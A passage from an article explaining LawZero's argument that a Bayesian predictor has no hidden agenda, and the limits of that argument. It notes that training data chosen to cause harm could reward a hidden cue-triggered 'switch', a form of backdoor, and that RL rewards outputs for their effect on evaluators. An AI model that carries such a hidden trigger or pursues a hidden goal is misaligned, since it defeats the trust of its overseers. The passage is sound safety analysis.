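At very low losses, the share must fall again, because a goal that adds 0.000008 nats can't be present in a predictor whose residual loss is smaller than that. In the limit, the predictor matches the Bayesian posterior exactly, and the paper shows that the system is then safe without any assumption about C_bad. This result still depends on the paper's assumption that the posterior itself reflects the relevant dangers.

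The safety argument applies only to predictors trained in the way it describes. The proposed predictor starts from random weights, not an existing language model. Most current language models go through reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs for their effect on evaluators. The paper also does not cover deliberate misuse, uncoordinated honest mistakes, adversarial queries, agents built around the predictor or groups of interacting predictors. LawZero, the nonprofit behind the project, describes the argument in its announcement as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee (*An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda*, 2026).

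The paper also excludes training data chosen to produce harmful predictions. Such data would reward the switch directly, as in the experiments with cue-dependent behaviour, so the switch could become likely even if almost no random networks have it.
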